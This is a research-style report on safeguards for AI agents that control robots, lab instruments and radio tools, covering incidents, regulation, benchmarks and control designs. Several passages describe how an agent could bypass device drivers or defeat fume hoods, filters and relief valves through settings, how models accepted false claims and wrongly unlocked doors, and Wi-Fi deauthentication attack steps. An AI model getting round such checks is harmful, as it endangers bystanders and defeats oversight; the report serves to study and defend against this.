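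A two-legged robot can tip over if it stops suddenly, so braking harder does not necessarily help. Its stopping time also depends on where it is in its stride. It can stop quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. An installer has to assume that a person will appear when the robot needs the most time to stop.

Ding and colleagues interrupted communication with the robot in four ways, three times each. The robot stopped upright in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to show how often rare failures occur. In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machines, the final step is carried out by two power switches, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. No equivalent figure exists for the G1's balancing software, which is proprietary and runs on an ordinary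 computer. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the complete system is certifiable.

The light curtain and safety controller work independently of the agent, but the last step of the protective stop relies on the robot's own computer. An agent that can install software there or overload the processor could interfere with the stop, so an operator should at least keep the agent's programs on another machine. An overhead tether that catches the robot when it falls would make cutting the power safe again, but it would confine the robot to the area below the tether.

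Some manufacturers try to make a robot's fall less likely or less harmful. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5, a warehouse robot from Agility Robotics that looks for people and then moves aside, stops or sits down. Sitting makes sense because a seated robot balances more easily and has less far to fall. However, the robot has to detect the person and complete the movement before any of these responses can help.

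ISO is still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that balance actively, on legs or on wheels. According to ISO's original proposal, the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. In June 2026 ISO listed ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft, an early stage at which experts can still change a good deal. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from the robot component supplier Novanta, gives a three-year timetable starting in July 2025, which would mean publication around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a European version, begun in January 2026.

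### Injuries at robot shows in China

None of the rules described so far would cover a child watching a robot dance. ISO 10218 is for workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults, and ISO expressly excludes hazards that arise "when the public or non-working adults have access". The assumed walking speed and the force limits do not suit children either. If a child ran towards the robot in the earlier example at 3 metres per second, the separation distance would have to grow from 1.2 to about 1.75 metres.

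Several injuries of this kind have occurred in China, where renting out humanoid robots for shows has become a large business. In *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 胡 (Hu, 2026) cites market research estimating robot rentals at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and forecasting more than 10 billion in 2026. Operators need no licence. One former operator told Hu that a quick learner could master a common model in an hour or two, and that colleagues' robots had bumped into children.

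In November 2025, a staff member at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, misjudged the safe distance while demonstrating a robot during a kindergarten group's visit. The robot kicked a five-year-old girl on the upper lip. The museum later confirmed a settlement with her parents. A person was operating the robot, so the kick was not an AI system's decision.

In March 2026, four humanoid robots performed on a stage in a shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong province. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly warned people to keep back, but curious children climbed over it to touch the robots. One robot was performing a continuous martial arts routine when its leg struck and injured a boy who had crossed the cordon. A representative of the rental company said that after receiving its instruction, the robot could not stop the performance in time. The robot was apparently carrying out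 a set sequence of movements that continued regardless of who was nearby, so the injury did not require anyone to misjudge the distance at the moment of the kick.

Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, describes a third kick, reported in June 2026. In a video from Xinjiang, a Unitree G1 spins round and kicks a boy, who doubled over and fell but was not seriously injured. Engineers said that the robot was working "as intended". Prada does not say whether a person was steering the robot, it was following a routine or software had chosen the movement. If the engineers were right, the kick was intended and the mistake was letting a child stand within reach of it.

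There is no evidence that an AI agent chose the movements in any of these cases. They are still useful, because an agent that selects "spin kick" from a list of available movements would create the same danger as a human who presses a button. The cases also show the limits of relying on skilled operators and cordons, since an operator can misjudge a distance and a child can ignore a cordon. A sensor linked to a protective stop would have reacted to the boy in Linyi, but perhaps too late. If a robot took 1.1 seconds to halt, as in the Siemens calculation, a child running at 3 metres per second would cover 3.3 metres in that time. A robot spinning on one leg might take longer to stop.

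A solid barrier beyond the reach of the robot's limbs therefore protects an audience better. Zhou Di, an engineer whom Hu interviewed, recommends one when robots kick or swing their arms. Zhou also wants compulsory limits on torque and range of movement, a nearby emergency stop button and training for operators. Zhou says that many shows leave the robot at full strength because it looks more impressive, and that crowds easily block its sensors.

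Beijing is testing rules for such shows. Hu cites media reports of a pilot scheme for commercial robot performances in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area (Beijing E-Town). Authorities supervise the whole process, a safety officer attends each show, and fixed venues have electronic fences to keep the robots inside the performance area. The scheme is called "sandbox approval", which here means a supervised trial of new rules, not a software sandbox. Beijing Municipal Government's *Digital Humans Now Permitted for Commercial Shows* (2026) describes an earlier regulatory sandbox in the same zone, for virtual performers on screens.

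In a case like Xiangyang, the safety officer could move the children back before the demonstration. An electronic fence would have done little in Linyi, where the robot stayed on its stage and the boy came to it. Such a fence works better for a robot that moves around, much as a buffer zone keeps a drone away from people on the ground. Hu reports no results from the pilot.

International standards may eventually fill part of this gap. In June 2026, a revised version of ISO 13482, the ISO standard for service robots in personal and commercial use, was in the final approval stage. It probably suits a robot in a shopping centre better than the draft for industrial humanoids does. However, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, few dealt with standards, and standards lagged behind the technology.

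### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will change the legal duties of robot makers. It replaces a directive from 2006, and its main provisions apply from 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, but IBF Solutions lists the correction. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can remain on sale. Because the new law is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). It will also apply in Northern Ireland, according to a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly.

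The Regulation is better suited to bystanders than ISO 10218, because it requires manufacturers to protect any "exposed person", meaning anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, whether a trained worker or a visiting child. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to reduce them, document the result and supply instructions.

Several of the new duties bear on robots that an AI system controls:

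- A connection to another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a dangerous situation. The machine must also record interventions in its safety-related software.
- The control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard.
- A machine that learns or acts with some autonomy must not go beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.
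- Neither the machine nor its operators may change the limits of safety functions in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- If a safety function itself relies on machine learning that can change its behaviour, an independent body must take part in the assessment.

The last duty applies, for example, to a self-learning vision system that detects people and stops the robot. It does not apply merely because an agent chooses the robot's tasks while an ordinary laser scanner provides the protective stop. Manufacturers therefore have a practical as well as a technical reason to keep the model out of the safety function.

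In a *Joint industry position*, industry groups asked the European Commission to delay the cybersecurity duties until 11 December 2027 and the assessment of AI systems by at least two years. IBF Solutions explains that a technical standard for protection against tampering was behind schedule, which made it hard for manufacturers to know how to comply. That complaint is fair, though manufacturers should have expected the basic duty to keep strangers from altering a safety system.

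The EU instead changed how the Regulation fits with its AI Act, through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains the amendment in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Without it, the maker of a robot with an AI safety component might have needed two separate assessments. The Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply from January 2027, but the detailed AI requirements for machines will be missing until the Commission adds them.

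Some laboratory robots may fall outside these rules, because the Regulation exempts machines specially designed and built for temporary research use in a laboratory. A home-made robot for an agent experiment could qualify, but an ordinary commercial arm is not exempt just because a laboratory buys it.

An operator can also take on the manufacturer's duties by modifying a machine. This happens if the manufacturer did not plan the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and new protective measures become necessary. The change may be purely digital. Connecting an agent to a robot arm inside a locked fence would probably not meet this test, because the fence protects people from any movement the arm can make. Connecting the agent might meet the test if the arm has no fence and the manufacturer assessed it for one slow, repetitive task.

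## Laboratory instruments under agent control

Most laboratory instruments move less than a robot arm, but many handle solvents, compressed gases, living cells or laser beams, which can leave the room. An emergency stop is also less effective at containing these hazards than at stopping an arm. A spilled solvent, for example, keeps evaporating after the pump stops.

Several laboratories have let agents run their instruments through the Model Hardware Standard. Anthropic developed the standard from a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a US biology institute, and previewed it on 27 August 2026.

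### How an agent runs an instrument

The central part of the standard is the driver. A laboratory sets it up and uses it roughly as follows:

1. Somebody writes a driver for the instrument. It offers "read" commands, which return a measurement, and "write" commands, which change a setting.
2. Staff add notes in ordinary language about facts that the code does not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. They can write the notes themselves or answer questions from an agent.
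3. The driver turns the notes into a reference file, which lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.
4. The agent reads the file and sends commands through the Model Context Protocol, a command line or program code.
5. For work that takes very long or has to run faster than a model can reason, the agent writes a script that combines many commands. The instruments can then run the script without the model.

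If a heater's file gives a limit of 80 °C, the driver should reject a request for 200 °C, however good the agent's reasons seem. At Janelia, such limits keep an agent from bleaching a microscope sample with too much laser power. But the limits cover only the dangers somebody thought of when writing the notes, and a heater's driver has no information about what is in the flask. If an agent conducted the interview, a person should compare the finished file with the instrument's manual.

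*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a post on the blog elmerdata.ai, points out that even a "read" command can have physical effects, because some measurements use up material or expose a specimen to light. The laboratory therefore has to classify each command by its effect rather than its name.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how firmly the limits hold. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the preview by the software company noze, says that Anthropic had not published the specification, a set of conformance tests or a written security model by 29 August. QuEra, a quantum computer company and one of the partners, says that the standard enforces limits, interlocks and emergency stops independently of the model, but that enforcement could still run in a program on the same host as the agent. If the agent can also reach the manufacturer's control software, it may be able to operate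 the instrument without going through the driver. One plate reader in the pilots had no programming interface, only on-screen buttons, which any agent with control of that screen could click.

### The laser at QuEra

The most detailed figures come from QuEra's pilot. QuEra's computers use lasers that have to stay at an exact frequency. Feedback electronics "lock" each laser to that frequency, but vibration or a change in temperature can break the lock. Restoring it is difficult because the laser can settle at a wrong frequency and still look locked, and an expert needs five to ten minutes to do it. QuEra already had a recovery script, but noze reports that it worked only 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt.

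QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude, with control of equipment worth about $0.7 million, developed a better script on a test laser. Claude worked mostly overnight. One instance of Claude proposed an improvement, a second wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the laser, and a fourth read the results and decided what to change.

QuEra then disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, without giving the script any information about the disturbance. The script restored the correct frequency in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easier disturbances and 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. QuEra attributes all five failures to one condition of the test equipment, and the script correctly reported each one. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own during the pilot, and the script restored it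 every time.

The 99.3% is the success rate of a fixed script that runs without the model, so it does not show how reliably an agent would make the same decisions live. The script has a safety advantage because an engineer can read it beforehand and see every command it might send. The figure also measures recovery rather than safety. The test laser originally lost its lock 1.6 times an hour, so a script that fails in 0.7% of cases would fail about once every 88 hours. That is acceptable for a laser that can try again, but it falls far short of performance level d for robot safety functions.

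In a second task, the agent stayed in control while it adjusted twelve settings of the feedback electronics. It tried about 12,500 combinations, and the system reversed every change that broke the lock. With the final settings, the laser ran for about 19 hours without losing its lock. Testing settings and reversing the bad ones suits a laser, where a bad setting usually wastes a few seconds, but would be much less suitable for a chemical reaction, because nobody can reverse a reaction that has overheated.

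QuEra's laser specialist more than once caught the agent pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong. According to noze, the agent could not diagnose faults in the physical equipment, and it often stopped to ask permission for slightly risky steps, so some experiments waited all night for an answer. QuEra preferred these delays to having an agent that was not careful enough.

### Foaming samples and changed experiments

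The biotechnology company Genentech used an agent to automate a common test for how much protein a sample contains. The agent controlled a liquid handler (a machine that dispenses small volumes), a robot arm and a plate reader. It arrived at flow rates of about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a thicker protein solution, which Genentech's specialists considered reasonable. It also recovered from several errors by itself, such as failures to pick up a pipette tip.

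When the protein solution foamed, the bubbles distorted the measured volume and interfered with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface. Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs, and Genentech's researchers had to explain that the problem was physical.

Claude apparently made matters worse by retrying in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and produced more bubbles. Both noze and elmerdata.ai report this, but they draw on the same Genentech account of the pilot, so neither confirms the other. Anthropic's own summary describes the misdiagnosis but does not mention the retries. Once the researchers told Claude to use a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run.

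The foam harmed nobody, but every retry seems to have been within the instrument's limits, and repeated retries could be dangerous elsewhere. For example, an agent that responds to a blocked tube by pumping again raises the pressure behind the blockage. A cap on the number of retries would limit both mistakes, even if the agent never works out the cause.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the safeguards by creating six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. With only six trials, however, the true rate of blocking such faults could be as low as about 61% (the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). None of the faults involved a leak or a dangerous mixture.

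The Carnegie Mellon agent then measured how a dye's effect changed with its concentration. It judged the first result too poor, threw the plate away, halved the highest concentration and ran the test again without asking anyone. The researchers had given it this freedom, and the dye was a harmless substitute for a drug. With a toxic compound, each repeat would have produced more toxic waste. At the University of Washington, an agent watched a reaction that copies DNA and asked the researcher whether to stop it. A laboratory can choose either arrangement under the same standard, so it should decide in advance which materials an agent may use without asking, and how much.

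### Tests of laboratory safety

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests what models know about laboratory hazards. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios in which the model has to identify hazards or predict consequences. The paper reports results for 19 models from the generation of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o answered up to 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

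They also found that letting models look up reference material often made the results worse, and this finding may have aged better. Giving an agent the safety manual therefore doesn't guarantee that it will apply the right page.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on camera images instead of written questions. A robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists recorded scenes at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The researchers used these scenes to build 164 tasks at four levels of danger. The model should carry on when a task is harmless, check its work when the risk is low, stop and alert somebody when it is moderate, and refuse when it is high. The models had to name the unsafe objects, explain the hazard and write a plan, but they did not control the robot.

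| | Multiple-choice score | Safety score | Serious hazards underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 45.7% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32b, made for robots | 74.1 | 36.6 | 50.0% |

The model with the best multiple-choice score, o3, underestimated nearly half of the serious hazards, so a good quiz result is weak evidence of how a model will behave at the bench. Models also tended to overlook transparent glassware, which is common in chemistry laboratories. Sun and colleagues found that performance fell substantially when they removed the explicit safety rules from the instructions.

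The safety score is an average of several measures, some of which measure how closely answers match the experts' lists, so a score of 54 does not mean that 46% of tasks would end in an accident. Newer models may well do better, but even one that matched the human experts would underestimate about one serious hazard in eighteen, which is too many for it to serve as the last barrier.

*SafeLab* tests how safely robots carry out plans in 64 simulated tasks, such as pouring liquids, pressing instrument controls and rearranging glassware. It counts a run as a safe success only if the robot reaches the goal without a safety violation. In each of three task areas, the five control systems tested had safe success rates more than 30 percentage points below their ordinary success rates. A test that checks only whether the robot delivered the right volume, for example, would miss liquid splashed on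 the bench.

The researchers then trained a small additional controller to make limited corrections to the robot's movements, which raised the safe success rate by 33 to 43 percentage points in simulation. When they replayed 50 recorded runs on real equipment, the simulation had predicted the safety outcome correctly in 43 of them. The simulation is therefore useful for finding bad controllers, but it is wrong too often to certify that a controller is safe.

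These tests mostly concern the experiment, the equipment and people near the bench. SafeLab lists spills and equipment damage as typical harms. A robot that heats a solvent under a working fume hood would probably count as safe, because the hood carries the vapour away from the staff and the test doesn't cover where it goes next.

The same gap appears when software turns written rules into automatic checks. *LabGuard* (2026) does this for laboratory robots, using sources that include standard chemical warnings. The warnings cover ventilation, fire and waste, but the main checks made from them limit the robot's movements and heating and enforce the order of steps. These checks can stop a robot from tipping a bottle too fast, but they cannot detect whether the ventilation is on or where the waste pipe leads.

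### Routes out of the room

Most laboratory barriers against releases are much older than AI. The table lists the main ones and shows how an agent could defeat them by changing ordinary settings, without attacking any software.

| Route | Main barriers | How an agent's settings could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Fumes | Fume hood, filter or scrubber, tall exhaust stack | Boils a liquid too fast or reduces the airflow |
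| Fire | Small quantities, separate temperature cut-out, fire-resistant walls | Chooses a temperature that is safe for the heater but not for the liquid |
| Pressure | Relief valve or bursting disc | Closes a valve in front of the relief device, or adds chemicals faster than the device can vent |
| Waste | Separate sealed containers, no connection to the drain | Sends liquid to the wrong container or opens a valve to the sink |
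| Biological material | Safety cabinet, filtered air, sterilisation, containment level | Shortens sterilisation, lowers the airflow or mixes so hard that droplets form |
| Laser light | Opaque enclosure, shutter linked to the door | Points the beam elsewhere or changes to a wavelength that the filters do not block |

A fume hood pulls air from the room and usually discharges it above the roof, often without cleaning it. It protects the staff by sending the fumes outside, where the wind dilutes them. The concentration in the exhaust is

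*C* = *G* / *Q*

where *G* is the rate at which the vapour forms and *Q* is the airflow. Suppose an agent boils away a litre of acetone, about 790 grams, in ten minutes, so *G* is 1.3 grams per second. A hood with an opening of 1.5 by 0.5 metres and an air speed of 0.5 metres per second has a *Q* of 0.375 cubic metres per second. The exhaust then contains about 3.5 grams per cubic metre, or 1,500 parts per million, which is above the US workplace limit of 1,000 for an eight-hour average. The wind would normally dilute this to a harmless level before it reached a neighbour's window. A much more toxic gas might need a scrubber, a device that washes the gas out of the exhaust. If the agent can also halve the airflow, for instance through an energy-saving mode, the concentration doubles.

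An interlock can cut a heater's power whenever a sensor in the ventilation duct measures too little airflow. Limiting the quantity of chemical within the agent's reach works even if every sensor fails, because a one-litre bottle cannot release more than a litre. That limit disappears if the agent can order supplies or pump from a large drum.

Fire is the clearest example of why a device limit is not enough. Many laboratory hotplates can reach 300 °C, and a driver may correctly give that as the maximum, but diethyl ether, a common solvent, can ignite without a spark at roughly 160 to 180 °C. A person should therefore set a separate temperature cut-out by hand for the liquid in use, and the agent should have no way to change it. Smoke can spread to other tenants, and US building codes allow smaller quantities of flammable liquids on higher floors.

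A relief valve is harder for an agent to defeat because the pressure itself opens it, without electricity or software. It still has to release the gas somewhere safe. Liquid nitrogen, which laboratories use for cooling, expands to about 700 times its volume when it warms up. If an agent left a filling valve open and 50 litres escaped, the liquid would become about 35 cubic metres of gas. In a closed room of 150 cubic metres, this would lower the oxygen level from 21% to about 16%, well below the 19.5% threshold for oxygen-deficient air under US rules. Some of the gas could also collect in a basement or lift shaft. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested were relatively weak on very cold liquids. An oxygen sensor that closes the supply valve would work regardless of the agent's knowledge of nitrogen, and a smaller tank would reduce the harm if the sensor failed.

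A series of individually permitted commands can produce dangerous waste. A liquid handler might rinse with bleach after one experiment and with acid after the next. If both rinses go into the same bottle, they produce chlorine gas. Separate bottles prevent this only if their tubes lead to different outlets and the agent cannot switch the waste from one outlet to the other.

Quantity limits help less with living organisms, because a small amount can multiply. Laboratories instead use four containment levels, from ordinary benches for harmless microbes to sealed suites for the most dangerous. Staff choose the level for each organism and procedure, so if an agent changes either one, the level may no longer be right. An agent that controls the steriliser could shorten a cycle to save time. The steriliser's controller should not release a load until it has recorded the full time and temperature.

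Laser light can travel much further than people expect. The distance at which a beam stops being dangerous to the eye is approximately

*d* = (√(4*P* / π*E*) − *a*) / *φ*

Here *P* is the beam's power, *E* the highest safe intensity, *a* the beam's initial diameter and *φ* the angle at which it spreads. For a one-watt infrared beam at 800 nanometres, *E* is about 16 watts per square metre for a ten-second exposure. If the beam starts 2 millimetres wide and spreads by one thousandth of a radian, *d* is about 280 metres. A mirror turned towards a window could therefore endanger someone in another building, who would hardly notice the light.

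An opaque metal cover contains the beam at any setting. Coloured windows and safety glasses are less reliable because each type blocks only certain wavelengths. QuEra's agent set up a laser at a second wavelength in one unattended night. QuEra reports no safety problem, but in a laboratory that relied on coloured filters, such a change could remove the protection even if the power never rose. Limits on the agent's wavelength settings should account for what the filters block as well as for the laser.

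People in the room are also an informal barrier, since they smell solvents and hear when a pump sounds wrong. Much of the appeal of laboratory agents is that they can work at night, when nobody is there to notice these signs.

### Accidents that reached people outside

Anthropic and QuEra report no injury, fire or chemical release in the pilots. This is weak evidence of safety, because the pilots were short, took place at only a few sites and had experts nearby. They also provide no evidence about the safety of other automated laboratories.

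Zhou and colleagues cite US reports of 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental chemical releases between April 2020 and July 2024. These general figures are of only limited use here because most such reports come from industry, and the figures do not separate automated sites from others or staff from neighbours.

A fire at the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouse in Andover, England, is a closer comparison, although it involved neither a laboratory nor an AI agent. In February 2019, an electrical fault in a charging unit set fire to a robot, and the fire destroyed the building. The authorities evacuated nearby homes because they feared that ammonia used for refrigeration on the site might explode. An operator who assesses only the equipment an agent controls would miss a hazard like the ammonia.

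Biological releases from conventional sites have travelled further. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease infected cattle on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where two organisations worked with the virus. Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that contaminated waste water had probably leaked from old drains, and that construction vehicles had carried the virus away in mud. Checking the settings of laboratory instruments would not have revealed the faulty drains.

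In the summer of 2019, a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made an animal vaccine used expired disinfectant, so its exhaust gas still contained live *Brucella* bacteria, which cause a long-lasting fever. The wind carried them across part of the city, and more than 10,000 people later tested positive. The release ended in August, but the first infections were found only in November, at a veterinary institute downwind. An agent that checked the disinfectant's expiry date before every batch could have prevented this, which is a fair argument for using agents in such factories, at least to check the work.

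## Checks between the agent and the device

An operator can have an agent's command checked in four places before a device acts on it. The model can check its own command, a person can approve it, a device gate can test it, or the hardware can make a dangerous action impossible. A device gate is a check outside the model that allows, changes or refuses each command. The limits in a Model Hardware Standard driver are a simple example.

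| Place | What it can take into account | Time per command | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Anything in its context, including rules in ordinary language | Up to several seconds | Accepts a false claim or a value that is almost right |
| A person | The same, plus what they know about the building and its neighbours | Seconds to hours | Approves out of habit, or is asleep |
| A device gate | Only the data and rules somebody has given it | About a millisecond | Applies an incomplete rule or trusts a faulty sensor |
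| The hardware | Nothing, since it treats every command alike | None | Blocks useful work too, so somebody removes it |

Unlike the other checks, a hardware limit doesn't depend on information about the command or its surroundings. For example, a 30 dB attenuator between a radio and its antenna cuts the indoor reach from the earlier figure of 99 metres to about 14, whatever power the agent requests.

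### Human approval in WiFiPenTester

Al-Sinani and Mitchell designed their Wi-Fi testing tool, WiFiPenTester, around human approval. The language model (GPT-4o-mini in their prototype) only gives advice, and ordinary programs do all the transmitting. A session works as follows:

1. The operator agrees to put the Wi-Fi adapter into monitor mode, which lets it record any Wi-Fi traffic it can hear.
2. The tool listens without transmitting. It lists the networks in range with their channel, encryption, signal strength and number of connected devices.
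3. The tool shows the operator the text it would send to the model and the estimated cost. The operator approves or cancels the request.
4. The model ranks the networks by how feasible an attack looks and gives its reasons.
5. The operator chooses a target from the list.
6. With the operator's approval, the tool locks the adapter to the target's channel, sends deauthentication frames if necessary and records the devices reconnecting.

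Listening first is sensible because it avoids unnecessary transmissions. A person may also know things a scan can't show, such as that the second network on the list belongs to the dentist downstairs. But the tool does little to prompt the person to consider this, because its list doesn't show who owns the connected devices or whether the owners agreed to the test.

The ranking can even increase the risk to bystanders. The model tended to favour networks with strong signals and active devices, because the test needs a device that will reconnect, so the top-ranked network is likely to be in use. The paper's example of a deauthentication command includes an access point's address but not a client's. When no client is specified, that program addresses the frames to every device on the network, so an operator who thinks of the target as one router may disconnect a whole office.

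The tool also asks for approval often, sometimes only for the cost of using the model. An operator who has just approved two small payments may approve a transmission just as quickly. Al-Sinani and Mitchell did not measure how often operators catch a bad recommendation, and leave operators' trust and decision accuracy to future research. The information can also go out of date while the operator decides. In their tests, some networks that looked promising during the scan no longer produced a usable recording minutes later, because conditions had changed.

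A better approval screen would show the estimated reach, the other networks on the channel and the number of devices the command would disconnect. It would also mark any network not on the owner's written list. The person would still have to be awake to approve the command, as QuEra's overnight delays showed.

### Risk tiers for the Flipper Zero

Requiring approval is practical only if some actions are exempt. Tools that let a language model operate the Flipper Zero assign each action a risk tier, which determines whether the user must approve it. Vesper (written V3SP3R by its developers) has four tiers. Its *Security Policy* lets the model read files without approval, requires approval to transmit infrared signals and requires a double tap to transmit by radio. According to the policy, a user can unlock system-level operations, although Tom's Hardware's *Flipper Zero pen-testing tool gets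 an AI-powered companion app* describes them as blocked outright.

Two similar projects use almost the same labels. FlipperAgent's *Security Policy* puts 27 tools in the low tier, 16 in the medium tier and 8 in the high tier. PromptZero (2026) adds a critical tier for its most dangerous tools.

| Tool | Tier of a radio transmission | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| V3SP3R | High | The user has to tap twice |
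| FlipperAgent | High | The command runs with a warning |
| PromptZero | Critical, if destructive | The user sees a preview and must confirm after a two-second delay |

A label of "high" therefore stops the command in one tool until a person acts, but only produces a warning in another.

None of these tiers shows who is in range. Suppose a PromptZero user sends the same signal twice, first inside a closed shielded box and then beside an open window in a block of flats. The tier is the same both times, and the preview shows the same frequency, modulation and raw data, but only the second transmission can reach a neighbour. FlipperAgent describes its classification as a "static lookup", which means that the program looks up the tool's tier by name in a table. The lookup does not take into account the place, the time or the people nearby.

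In an example from PromptZero's instructions, a user asks the tool to scan for Wi-Fi networks and disconnect the strongest one. The tool finds 12 access points, selects one with a signal of -31 dBm and starts sending deauthentication frames. If that access point transmits at 20 dBm, it is roughly 2 to 3.5 metres away under the earlier assumptions about path loss, so it could be the user's own router or one behind the neighbour's wall. Signal strength gives a rough idea of distance but doesn't show who owns the network, and in the example the tool doesn't ask.

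PromptZero mainly targets a modified firmware that removes the official firmware's regional frequency limits, so the user loses a check inside the device and gets a confirmation prompt instead. FlipperAgent has a similar weakness. It puts the permitted targets in the model's instructions, but states that "scope enforcement is advisory". It also doesn't treat radio interference from authorised testing as a security vulnerability, although the interference might affect neighbours.

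The tiers are still useful for deciding which actions need attention. PromptZero's read-only mode, for example, blocks every tool that writes, transmits or executes, which is a good default for an agent that only needs to scan radio signals. PromptZero's delay also makes it harder to confirm a transmission by reflex. Developers could improve a tool's tiers by taking location into account, so that the same transmission needs no approval in a shielded box but is forbidden beside a window.

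### What models miss when they check a command

Advisory rules rely on the model to follow them. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models follow such rules when they control a door lock. In the paper's simulated home, another agent asks the model to unlock the front door. The model can read the state of the house, unlock the door or decline.

The request is legitimate only if the main agent issued permission to this sender, for this door and for the current version of the home's records. A phone, camera or button must also have detected the resident less than 30 seconds ago, and the house must not be in vacation or lockdown mode.

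The researchers created 60 situations in which all the conditions held and 60 in which one data field was invalid. They presented each invalid situation twice, once with a bare request and once with an added claim, such as that someone had confirmed the resident's presence. This made 180 episodes for each combination of model configuration and defence. The six model configurations were Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B, each with and without reasoning, plus Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. The main comparison took 4,320 of the study's 9,510 episodes, and most of the others retested the two strongest defences with random variation in the models' output.

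| Defence | Wrongful unlocks, average | Range across configurations | Legitimate requests that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87% | 46–100% | 1% |
| One line: confirm that the resident is home | 91% | 83–100% | 4% |
| All seven conditions in ordinary language | 25% | 7–88% | 17% |
| A separate model that checks each request | 18% | 3–48% | 9% |

The one-line rule did almost nothing to prevent wrongful unlocks. They fell slightly in five of the six configurations but rose from 46% to 100% with Mistral, which accounts for the apparent overall increase.

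In most cases without a full policy, the models unlocked the door whether or not the request contained a false claim. The clearest exception was Mistral without any rule, which unlocked the door in 2 of 60 cases after a bare request and in 53 of 60 after one with a false claim. It read the state of the house every time after the bare request but in only 10 cases when a claim was present, apparently relying on the claim instead of checking.

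When their instructions included all seven conditions, the models had read the invalid state before 177 of the 183 wrongful unlocks, so they failed mostly at comparing what they read with the rule. They accepted 69% of values that differed only in capitalization, 50% of those with an extra space or character, and 33% of readings that were one or two seconds too old.

Some of these errors would matter little in a real home. A resident whom a sensor detected 31 seconds ago is probably still there, and "Phone" is the same device as "phone". Under the full policy, Gemma and Qwen never accepted a clearly different value, while Mistral accepted 81% of such values. A careful model therefore makes smaller mistakes than the average suggests. Small mistakes can still matter with a transmitter, because a frequency that is wrong by one digit may belong to somebody else.

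Llama completed only 17 of 60 legitimate requests under the full policy, often because it stated that all the checks had passed and then stopped without unlocking the door. Its 15% rate of wrongful unlocks after requests with claims was mostly due to this failure to act rather than to caution. With random variation in its output, it completed more legitimate requests, but the rate of wrongful unlocks rose to an average of 61%.

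All the models were open-weight and compressed to run on local hardware. Stronger current models may well do better, but the study gives no error rate for them. An operator who relies on a model's judgement would have to measure its error rate again after every change of model or instructions.

### Rules that a model writes and a program enforces

The same models did much better when they translated the rules into a fixed policy before any request arrived. Each condition in the policy specifies a piece of data, a comparison and a permitted value. An ordinary program then makes the comparisons for every request. It never reads the message's free text, so a false claim there cannot influence it. The program refuses the request if a value is missing, has the wrong type or has a future timestamp.

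Zhan and colleagues asked each of the six configurations to write five such policies, for locks, a siren and a camera. Of the 30 policies, 28 passed an automatic check on the first attempt. The other two lacked a mandatory condition, and the model corrected both after an error message. Mistral wrote all five correctly the first time, even though it had wrongly unlocked the door in 88% of cases when it applied the full policy itself.

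In a test over a real network, the program refused all 682 invalid requests and allowed all 150 valid ones. The researchers generated the invalid requests from the policies' conditions, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The test shows that the program applies its policy correctly, but not that the policy is complete. When the researchers removed the two conditions about the resident's presence, the program admitted all 24 requests with missing or outdated presence data. The requests went to a test inbox, with no real lock attached.

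Each decision took about one millisecond. A model applying the full policy took 0.4 to 5.4 seconds, which would add to a robot's reaction time. The permitted age of the data also needs scrutiny. Although a limit of thirty seconds is reasonable for a resident at home, a person could walk 48 metres towards a robot in that time.

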